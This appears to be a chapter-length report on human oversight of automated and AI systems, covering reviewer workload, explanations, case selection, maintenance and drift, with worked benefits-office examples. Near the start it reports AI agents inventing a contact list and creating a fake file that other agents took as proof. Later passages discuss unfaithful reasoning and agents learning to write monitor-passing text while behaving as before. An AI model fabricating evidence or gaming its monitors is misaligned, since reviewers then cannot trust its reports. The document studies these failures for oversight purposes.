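*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, makes the same point about AI agents. Agents that each pass their own safety tests can still form an unsafe system, because some failures develop only over many rounds of interaction, and testing one agent with one question at a time won't reveal them.

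One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, when asked to look it up, created an empty file with a name suggesting an exported mailing list. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. The four searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each lost more than eight hours before a person ended the search.

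The human observers understood this mistake because anyone can grasp that a list doesn't exist. They would have had more trouble with an invented sales figure that three other agents had since used in their forecasts. Creating a file and opening it both look like ordinary work in the log.

Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" to mean that agents are too fast and too numerous for reviewers to examine what they do. Each added agent brings more actions and messages, and reviewers start approving them without checking. Saturation can last a long time before anything visibly fails, so a month without visible failures is not evidence that reviewers are keeping up. A separate problem, which they call illegibility, affects even reviewers who have enough time. Each agent's log may be readable, but the reasons for a decision are scattered across several logs.

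Their account of saturation draws on older research into automation, not on measurements of agent networks. Judging by their conversations with companies, few organisations deliberately connect agents across different parts of the business as of mid-2026. But coding agents already start other agents to work in parallel, and agents serving different employees can affect one another through a shared calendar or document.

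The easiest remedy is to control what agents pass to each other. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request in plain prose to a booking agent, leaving out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes what is usual for executives and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields would stop the booking, and a reviewer could spot them quickly. But a form removes some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, because its designer has to anticipate what will matter.

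Software can also search and summarise the logs. If another AI model writes the summary, it may miss the same problems as the first. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

When nobody can follow how a model works, the usual remedy is to explain its results after the fact. Some explanations list the factors that most influenced a result. Others describe a change that would have reversed it, such as €3,000 more in income.

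Experiments mostly suggest that such information does not help people catch errors. In a 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's estimates, and others also saw the simple formula behind them. Those who saw a formula with few factors could better predict the model's estimates, but seeing the formula made people worse at correcting large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to take in. The same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations in their pooled analysis either.

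Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023 from volunteers who solved mazes with an AI that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. On hard mazes, people followed wrong suggestions less often when the AI's route was drawn for them, because checking a line against the walls takes much less effort than solving the maze. Differences in how hard explanations are to check probably account for much of the disagreement between studies. An explanation helps people catch more errors when checking it is easier than redoing the task and a wrong answer leaves a visible flaw. A list of influential factors rarely meets these conditions, since a reviewer who reads that "employment history" counted most against an applicant still can't tell whether it should have. A quotation from the applicant's file, with the page open beside it, comes closer to meeting them, although the dermatologists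 who used CORA showed that people can misjudge sources too.

Explanations may also mislead the people a decision affects. Lima and colleagues argue that someone who learns why an algorithm rejected them may seem to have more control over the outcome than they do, and may then be blamed for it. They did not test this claim about perceptions with an experiment, but it gives a reason to be wary of explanations designed by the system's developer.

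### What a model's stated reasoning reveals

The reasoning a language model writes out before it answers can be plausible yet leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested for this in a 2025 study by adding hints to test questions and looking for cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

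Both models are old, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Reid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still regard the mismatch between stated and actual reasoning as well established, but they also count the written reasoning among the best tools for monitoring agents. A model uses it as a scratchpad, and can't reach the answer on some tasks without writing down certain steps. A complicated plan to evade a restriction is therefore more likely to leave traces in it than the influence of a single hint.

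Reasoning that describes a forbidden act gives a reviewer a strong reason to stop the agent, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the action is safe. Reid and colleagues add that developers can ruin this evidence by rewarding agents in training for reasoning that passes the monitors, since the agents may learn to produce acceptable text while behaving as before. They advise keeping the monitors' scores out of training altogether.

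### Seeing inside a system and holding it to account

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford set out ten limitations of the idea that observing a system gives people the knowledge to control it. Disclosure achieves nothing if nobody has the power to act on it, and it may then breed cynicism. It can harm people whose information is exposed. An organisation can also hide the important facts by releasing everything, like a company that answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. And disclosure often leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare the information by themselves.

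Their deeper objection is that governance must cover the people and institutions around the code, so they recommend examining how these work together with the code, not only the code itself. The Australian aged care tool supports this view. If the department published every equation, the delegate would understand the result better but would still have to sign it.

The argument leaves room for disclosure to be useful, and its proponents accept that looking inside a system can yield insight and prompt further investigation. An advocate for older people who had the equations could show that the formula undervalues some condition and press for a change. Disclosure helps here because somebody outside the department has the skill and motive to use it.

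### Supervising without knowing every mechanism

People routinely supervise things they don't fully understand. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanisms are unknown, and that careful evidence of what works can matter more than an explanation. Anaesthetists used general anaesthetics for well over a century before scientists had a partial account of how they act. They knew from experience and trials what a dose would do, and they watched the patient's breathing and pulse. Pilots don't know every circuit in an aircraft, and a hospital manager can't follow every judgement a surgeon makes.

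Demanding full understanding can do harm. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may use only reasons the public can follow, and so lose part of what made them worth consulting. Similarly, a deployer that accepts only outputs a layperson can explain might discard a cancer detector's best findings.

This reply is partly convincing, but it relies on conditions that algorithmic systems often don't meet. A drug's composition stays the same after its trials, whereas a provider can update a model overnight. Anaesthetists know which signs mean danger and have time to respond, but the Boeing 737 MAX pilots lacked knowledge they needed. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend some ordinary management practices to agents, such as separating the power to propose actions from the power to approve them. The comparison with human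 colleagues is limited, though, because a hundred copies of one agent can make the same mistake at once, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them.

### A test for the reviewer's position

A reviewer needs to be able to recognise the failures that matter, from the information available and in time to prevent harm, which requires less than a full understanding of the system. An organisation can check this by listing those failures and writing down, for each one, what the reviewer would see and how long they would have before the harm was done. If nobody can say what the reviewer would see, the organisation shouldn't count on the reviewer to catch that failure.

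An experienced aged care delegate could often recognise a mistake in time. They have the assessment in front of them and more than a few seconds to read it, so they could see that a level is far too low for someone who can't get out of bed, even without having seen the system's equations. But they lack the power to act on what they see. A trader watching the fund's sale on 6 May 2010 probably wouldn't have recognised the problem in time. The trader could have seen the price falling, but the volume figures didn't distinguish real buyers from programs trading with one another, and the steepest fall was over in minutes. A price limit in the selling program would have protected the fund better than a more attentive trader.

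Whether someone can understand a system well enough can also depend on the kind of failure. A recruiter who reads each application next to its score may notice that the software has missed a degree, but can't tell from one file that the software marks women down by a few points on average, however good the attached explanation is. Detecting that requires someone to compare the results for hundreds of applicants, which is a different job from reviewing individual cases.

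## Planning the review

An organisation has to know which mistakes its reviewers are meant to stop before it can say how many reviewers it needs. A sensible order is to list the errors that would do real harm, find the last point at which someone can stop each one, choose the cases a person will see, budget the time, and only then define the reviewer's role. An organisation that starts by appointing a reviewer will probably send that person every case, which is often a poor plan.

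### Harmful errors and the last chance to stop them

Imagine a benefits office whose software decides claims, adjusts payments and sends letters demanding repayment. Its list might begin like this:

| Error | Last point at which the office can stop it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a valid claim | Before the refusal letter goes out | A reviewer with the claimant's file |
| Stopping a payment by mistake | Before the next payment run | A reviewer who can keep the payment going |
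| Demanding money the claimant never owed | Before the debt letter goes out | A reviewer who can see the payslips |
| Paying more than the legal maximum | Before the payment run | An automatic check |
| Paying one group slightly less on average | No point in any single case | A comparison of results across many cases |

Only some of these errors need a human reviewer. A program can check whether a payment exceeds a legal maximum more reliably than a person can, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated pre-checks for anything that needs no judgement.

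According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm in an industrial plant should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out. The same rule works for review points. A reviewer who first sees a stopped payment an hour before the payment run has no time to phone the claimant. The office can schedule the review earlier or move the deadline, for instance by holding every debt letter for a week.

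A well-placed review can still fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income welfare recipients reported and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

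### Choosing the cases

People don't naturally choose well which cases to check when they have more cases than time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and some found it frustrating.

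In discussion, participants suggested better ways to choose, such as checking answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and the work of students whom the AI had placed just below the pass mark. Some also proposed checking whatever was easiest or most fun, which is a good reason for the organisation to set the selection rule itself. The study is evidence of how people approach the job and what they want from it, but it didn't measure how many marking errors anyone found, so it can't show which method catches the most.

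The benefits office should prioritize cases for review by how much harm the decision could cause. A person should review a decision that could leave a family without income, even when the software reports fairly high confidence. The office can then rank the other cases by how uncertain they are. The EDPS recommends that software show confidence scores, but warns that systems often fail to recognize cases they can't handle reliably and may process them anyway. So the office also needs fixed rules for when to pass a case to a person, such as when income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

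Reviewers who receive only the cases the system marks as doubtful will never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A small random sample of the remaining cases can reveal such mistakes, but it protects few people, especially if the office draws it after the decisions have taken effect.

### The benefits office in numbers

The following assumptions are all invented:

- The software makes 10,000 decisions a week, of which 200 are wrong, and every error does equal harm.
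- Five reviewers each spend 35 hours a week on files, which gives 10,500 minutes.
- The 1,000 most doubtful decisions contain 120 of the errors, and the 2,000 most doubtful contain 150.
- Reviewers catch 15% of errors with about one minute per file, 50% with 5.25 minutes and 70% with 10.5 minutes.

| Cases sent to reviewers | Minutes per case | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
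| All 10,000 | 1.05 | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| 1,000 most doubtful | 10.5 | 120 | 70% | 84 |
| 2,000 most doubtful | 5.25 | 150 | 50% | 75 |

If reviewers have *T* minutes for *n* cases, they stop *E*(*n*) × *c*(*T*/*n*) errors, where *E*(*n*) is the number of errors among those cases and *c*(*T*/*n*) is the share they catch when they spend *T*/*n* minutes on each case. Sending them more cases raises *E* but lowers *c*.

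Reviewing 1,000 cases is better than reviewing all of them as long as 120 × *c* is more than 30, so the catch rate has to be above 25%. This conclusion would hold even if the assumed 70% were far too high. The choice between 1,000 and 2,000 cases is much less certain. If reviewers caught 57% of errors in 5.25 minutes instead of 50%, reviewing 2,000 would be better. An office could try each option for a month before choosing.

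The result depends heavily on the ranking. A random 1,000 cases would contain about 20 errors, and reviewers who caught 70% of them would stop only 14, fewer than the 30 they would stop by glancing at everything. To stop more than 30 at that catch rate, the ranking must put at least 43 errors among the 1,000 cases, more than twice as many as in a random selection.

False alarms strengthen the case for reviewing only the doubtful files. If hurried reviewers of all 10,000 files wrongly reject just 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they create 98 new errors while stopping 30. The 1,000 doubtful files include 880 correct decisions, so even if reviewers wrongly reject 5% of those, they create 44 new errors while stopping 84. Errors are also easier to spot among the doubtful files because they are more common there, at 12% of decisions compared with 2% overall.

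The weakest assumption is that the catch rate rises so steeply with time. In an experiment with pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure did not make them follow wrong AI advice more often, though it seemed to pull their answers closer to that advice. The experiment recorded few such errors, so it could have missed an effect on how often they happen. Nobody can read a proper benefits file in a minute, but a reviewer who has ten minutes may not use them to look for errors.

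Even the best of these plans leaves 116 errors a week. Reviewers miss 36 of them and never see the other 80. The 9,000 decisions without a reviewer also fall under the EU and British rules on solely automated decisions, and a one-minute glance at every file would hardly change that. If the law doesn't allow automated refusals, the office could follow the New Zealand accident agency's plan and send every refusal to a person.

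### Limits on the workload

Fatigue is another reason to send reviewers fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or rejects the actions of an AI coding agent. An AI model scored 125 proposed actions for risk. Those above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran immediately. The simulated reviewer stopped every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, reliability fell by two percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20%.

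| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore peaked below full escalation at every capacity. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the peak follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas real reviewers rest between shifts. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the general idea but doesn't establish the shape of the curve.

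The 64% figure isn't a target for anyone else either. Turan labeled two thirds of the actions dangerous, so a reviewer who saw only a tenth of the actions would have missed most of the dangerous ones. But in the benefits example, where one decision in 50 is wrong, reviewing a tenth was the best of the three options.

Process industries such as oil refining have set limits on operators' workload for decades. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineering body, gathers the figures from the main standards. The target is about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process respond. More than two alarms in that time is poor, and more than ten is a flood that the operator can't manage effectively.

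Plants have often far exceeded these limits. The recommended rate comes to 144 alarms a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. Operators at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, before explosions there killed two people in 1998. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

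The numbers don't transfer to an office, because an alarm means that something already needs action, while most benefits files are correct and can wait until the afternoon. The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to work out their own limits. Anyone who wants to borrow the original numbers can consult EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the current edition of one of the guides behind them. An office can still use the method, which is to time how long one case takes to handle properly and derive the maximum rate from that. Plants also try to remove useless alarms instead of urging operators to concentrate harder. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant that found that nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity. If a single rule sends a benefits office half its doubtful files for a trivial reason, the office should change the rule.

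A limit needs a consequence when the system exceeds it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent's mandate should set how often it may refer actions to a person, and that too many referrals should either narrow what the agent may do or bring in a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope seems safer, because a second approver would face the same volume of referrals. Hiring is a slow remedy because, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, it raises review capacity linearly at best, while the load can grow at a compound rate. If its caseload grew by 5% a month, the benefits office would need nine reviewers instead of five after a year to keep spending 10.5 minutes on each file.

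### Defining the reviewer's role

The experts in the grading study kept going back to marking because nobody had made clear how overseeing differed from it. When they then designed screens on paper, two of the four groups removed the button for accepting each test and kept only one for finishing the whole task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Such designs suit a reviewer who is meant to look for patterns and pick out risky cases, but they would work badly for benefits refusals, because British guidance expects a person to take part in each such decision and the organisation to keep a record of it.

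A written role description for the benefits reviewer would list the errors to look for, the records to open, the decisions the reviewer may change, and the person who can halt the software when the same error keeps appearing. It should also cover what happens to files the reviewer doesn't have time to read. If those files will go through unread, managers should know that they have chosen this.

Reviewers need managers who let them override the system, and training the reviewers cannot ensure that. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared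 scrutiny from above.

Small burdens can also discourage reviewers from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting an output should therefore take no more clicks than approving it, and if the office wants reasons, it should ask for them in both cases. This makes every approval take longer, though a short list of reasons to choose from limits the delay. Extra effort doesn't always deter people with good evidence, as the child protection staff in Allegheny County showed.

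Reviewers also shouldn't gain from approving an output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an output should oversee it, and that organisations drop targets that reward volume. The evidence comes mainly from cases such as Robodebt, not from trials that compare independent reviewers with interested ones. A drawback of independent reviewers is that they know less about the work. AI agents often have no independent reviewer, since the person who approves an agent's actions is usually the one waiting for it to finish. A second person can at least check the few actions that would do serious damage.

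### Judging before seeing the output

Many public bodies show officials the system's answer first and then let them confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a Spanish tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the experiments, members of the public read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI. They were less accurate when the AI was wrong, especially if they saw its assessment before making their own.

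A newer experiment, Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested both wrong and right advice. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom problems, half of which came with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right were 1.9 times as high for those who had recorded their own answer first. When the advice was sound, the odds were 0.82 times as high, with a margin of error from 0.60 to 1.13. Judging first may therefore do no harm when the system is right, or it may lower the odds of a correct answer by a fair amount.

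One plausible reason for this drawback is that a compulsory check can make people more attached to a mistaken first view, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns. This may be one reason the dermatologists so often failed to adopt CORA's correct answers.

The larger drawback is time, because a reviewer who decides before seeing the system's recommendation does the whole job. If an unaided benefits decision takes 20 minutes, the five reviewers can handle 525 files a week instead of 1,000. The office could reserve the method for stopped payments and debt letters, where a wrong approval does the most harm. The method makes no sense for reviewing a thousand lines of code that an agent has already written.

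### Pauses and prompts

Judging first is the most demanding of the cognitive forcing functions, which are techniques for making people think before they accept an output. An online experiment on healthier meals, which Agudo and colleagues also discuss, compared it with two easier ones. People either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. When the AI was wrong, people in these three groups identified the ingredient to replace 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. The three techniques did about equally well, so a pause may achieve as much as a full judgement, at least for small tasks. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions.

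In a less encouraging study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. The measures failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people an organisation most wants to slow down.

The wording of a prompt matters as well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental load. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. An office should therefore try one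 prompt at a time and keep it only if reviewers catch more errors with it.

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias in experts doing tasks from their own work than in paid online workers judging matters they knew little about. Professionals may therefore have less bias to correct and gain less from a forced pause. They may also see the same prompt 200 times a week, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

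### Second reviewers, rotation and practice

A second reviewer can work after the first or in parallel. The EDPS notes that parallel review keeps the first judgement from biasing the second. If the second reviewer works after the first, they see that a colleague has already approved the file and may defer to the colleague, much as the colleague deferred to the software.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the benefits office has two people each spend 5.25 minutes on each of the 1,000 doubtful files, and each alone catches half the errors. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75% and stop 90 errors, slightly more than the 84 that one person stops by spending 10.5 minutes on each file. If the second reviewer catches only a fifth of what the first missed, they stop only 72. The pair also produces more false alarms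 if either can reject a decision alone. A second reviewer therefore makes most sense for a small group of dangerous cases, as in the Swedish breast screening trial.

Rotation serves two purposes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting fatigue by moving reviewers between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and by using compulsory breaks and shifts for long-running work. Mackworth's experiments on attention support the breaks. The EDPS relays a proposal to limit how long anyone holds an oversight post, so that reviewers don't come to favour the interests of the people they check. Neither source offers a trial of rotation in case review. Frequent rotation also loses experience, because someone who has read benefits files for two years can recognise an unusual one.

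Regular practice without the system is meant to preserve reviewers' ability to recognise mistakes. The colonoscopy studies leave the benefit for trained staff uncertain, so new staff should have priority for this practice. In the benefits office, two hours a week for each reviewer would take 600 of the 10,500 minutes. Some of that time would still be productive if reviewers practised on real claims that someone has to decide anyway. The EDPS also recommends training on examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which seeing such failures reduced automation bias.

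### What the measures cost

These measures all take up reviewers' time. Suppose the benefits office gives every reviewer the two hours of practice and a half-hour break each day, and adds a weekly random sample of 50 files at 10.5 minutes each. This takes 1,875 minutes in total, leaving about 8.6 minutes for each of the 1,000 doubtful files. The office then has to send reviewers fewer files, hire another reviewer or accept a lower catch rate. If it does none of these and only adds steps, reviewers will probably save time by clicking through the steps without really checking the files.

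Users may also dislike the measures that help. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance. In the meal experiment, people found the forcing versions more complex, and those who most wanted to keep using their version tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study found the question about changing a step more helpful, but the question about assumptions worked better.

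A company that sells oversight software may lose customers to a product that is more pleasant to use but catches fewer errors. Inside an organisation, managers can require a step that reviewers dislike, but they should still ask why reviewers dislike it. A reviewer who complains that the 30-second pause appears on files where nothing could go wrong is probably right, and the office can remove the pause from those files without losing much.

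## Maintaining and tuning the system

Under the benefits office's best review plan, 116 wrong decisions a week still reach people. The office can lower that number by maintaining and tuning the system, which means repairing and adjusting it over time instead of checking individual files.

Most automated systems already depend on such work, though outsiders rarely see it. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver advises anyone who can't see a human in the loop to "look for a bigger loop". He describes Brad, an engineer who builds automatic playlists at a music recommendation company. Brad changes how much weight the software gives to features such as tempo, then listens to the result. If he likes it, his teammates try it, then the whole company and small groups of users. If those users listen less, a manager reverses the change.

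In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson (2014) asks scholars of technology to start from breakdown and decay instead of invention. He argues that repair keeps systems going but mostly goes unseen, and he asks whether the people who do it know something that designers and users don't. The clerk who answers complaint calls in a benefits office may well be such a person, since she hears every week which payslips the software misreads.

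But Seaver describes how these systems work and doesn't claim that the people in the bigger loop protect anyone. Brad hears a bad song within minutes, while staff at a benefits office don't find out when someone is wrongly refused and gives up. They therefore have to look for errors, and they need the power to act on what they find.

### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose the office's software misjudges people who are paid every four weeks. Once a year two pay packets arrive in the same month, the software takes this for a doubled income, and it cuts the benefit. The office could find and repair the fault like this:

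| Step | In the benefits office | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect outcomes and complaints | Keep appeals, overrides, complaint calls and random checks in one record | Access to records that separate teams hold |
| Find patterns | Compare errors by date, region and type of income | Time away from casework and permission to analyse the files |
| Trace the cause | Discover the double pay packets | Power to get answers from the supplier and other departments |
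| Change data, rules or thresholds | Convert four-weekly pay to monthly pay | The system's owner, or a senior official if the change affects policy |
| Test the change | Rerun old files with known answers, then try a few live ones | A tester who can block the release |
| Record it | Note what changed, why, and who approved it | The owner, who also keeps the old version ready |
| Withdraw the system if repair fails | Return these decisions to staff | A named official who can stop the software the same day |

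The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has followed much of this cycle with 17 image-analysis programs that it built. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that one of them, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce an outline. Specialists then had to draw it from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists reported the failures one by one, and each looked unique. In its 2024 review, the team compared a year's failures and found that many came from a new type of scanner, specifically from very large images and very thin slices. It stopped sending such images to the program and developed a new model for them.

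Two other programs had stopped running. A stopped program leaves a reviewer with nothing to check, but the team noticed that the weekly count of runs had dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to the scans, so the software no longer recognised them, and the team updated the software's rules. In the other, a change in the clinic's technical systems had disconnected the program, and the clinic retired it because another model could do the same job.

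Cook and colleagues work for the clinic, and they do not report how many faults their monitoring missed. Run counts and crashes are also easier to monitor than wrong outlines that look plausible. To catch such outlines, the clinic still relies on people who correct outputs and report errors, so maintenance depends partly on case review.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals in a national US sample monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, mostly without continuously checking for decline. Organisations that want to do better have no settled monitoring method to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent".

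*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments define in advance which results will trigger a warning and which will stop the system, and that they keep a plan for returning to the previous version. It treats retraining, or rebuilding a model with new data, as an option only after staff have found the cause of the problem. The same caution makes sense for the benefits office. If it retrained its software on past decisions without correcting the wage error, the new version would probably repeat it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also lists restricting what a system does, which goes further than a small adjustment but stops short of withdrawal. For example, Seaver recounts that after Google's photo software labelled a picture of two Black friends as gorillas in 2015, engineers stopped it from labelling most nonhuman primates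 at all.

### What a repair does to the office's numbers

Suppose the wage repair removes 60 of the office's 200 weekly errors, reducing errors by the same proportion in doubtful files as in the rest. That leaves 140 errors, 84 of them in the 1,000 doubtful files, which used to contain 120. If reviewers still catch 70% of those 84, they stop about 59. About 81 errors then reach people each week, down from 116.

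The office could hardly get the same result from more review. To reduce the remaining errors to 81 without the repair, the five reviewers would have to catch 119 of the 120 errors in their files. If the office hired five more people and had them all review 2,000 files at 10.5 minutes each, they would stop 105 errors and leave 95.

How much a repair helps depends on where the errors were. If all 60 had been in the doubtful files, reviewers would have caught 42 of them anyway, and 98 errors a week would still get through. If all 60 had been in files that nobody reviews, only 56 errors a week would get through. The office should therefore search hardest for faults in decisions the software makes with confidence. Overrides can't reveal those faults because nobody reviews those files, so the office needs complaints, appeals and random checks to find them.

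The assumption that reviewers will still catch the same share of errors is probably too optimistic, because errors now make up 8.4% of the doubtful files instead of 12%, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. But the repair would still leave fewer uncaught errors than before unless the catch rate fell below about 29%.

### Choosing a threshold

Correcting the wage error makes some decisions right without making others wrong. Moving a threshold usually does both. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 new claims a week a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that the claimant isn't entitled, and refuses every claim that reaches the threshold. The figures are again invented:

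| Refuse at a score of | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 80 | 10 | 80 | 90 |

A technician told to minimise errors would choose a threshold of 70. A threshold of 80 would refuse 20 fewer entitled people each week but make 40 more wrongful payments. Anyone who considers a wrongful refusal more than twice as bad as a wrongful payment would prefer 80 to 70. For someone who considers a wrongful refusal less than two thirds as bad as a wrongful payment, 60 is best.

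The office can estimate from past cases how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce, but it can't determine from them how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one family from missing rent. A minister or senior official who is accountable for both kinds of error should decide that, preferably in public, and the technician can then work out the threshold. If the office leaves the choice to the technician, its policy defaults to minimizing total errors, which treats both kinds as equally bad.

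### A decline that no single case would reveal

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a formula to estimate how likely each of its more than five million primary care patients is to enter hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied one version of the formula to records from 2016 to 2020 and compared the scores with patients' actual outcomes. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,288 more patients wrongly flagged as high-risk.

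Overall accuracy stayed at 89.9%, because most patients remain well and the formula correctly puts most of them outside the top tenth. Someone who watched only that figure would have missed the decline. A doctor would not have noticed it from one flagged veteran who stayed healthy either, since more than four in five flagged patients stayed healthy even at the start.

The formula seems to have become hardly any worse at ranking patients, since it flagged about 48% of those who were later admitted to hospital or died in both the first and the last year. But these outcomes fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, mostly during the pandemic, while the system kept flagging a tenth of everyone. Kolla and colleagues recommend retraining the formula for large, lasting shifts and recalibrating it for small, frequent ones. Recalibration adjusts the scores without changing the formula's structure, and they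 acknowledge that it may not suit a score based on rank, since it can leave the patients in the same order. The agency could flag fewer people, but it would then miss more of those who fall ill, so this is again a policy choice.

The study came too late to help anyone who relied on the scores at the time. The researchers began their analysis in 2023 and published it in August 2025. It shows that the agency could have detected the decline in its own records, but only by checking them every year.

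### A law that changed while the software did not

Australians on unemployment benefit have to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. In April 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials "may", rather than "must", reduce or cancel the payments of people who persistently fail to complete these tasks without a reasonable excuse. Officials then had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But nobody changed the software, and 964 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled before the government stopped these decisions in July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

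In each case, an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the official recorded the failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment. The official never considered the new question, and the software provided no opportunity to do so.

The employment department, DEWR, had drafted the change believing it would only support existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" before the bill reached parliament, but accepted DEWR's assurance that its processes could stay the same.

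DEWR and Services Australia both had quality checks, which failed for a similar reason. DEWR's checks mainly tested whether staff had made individual decisions properly, and the Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's software tests checked the system against the law. Services Australia's checks would probably have missed the fault too, because its staff also believed that the automation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else.

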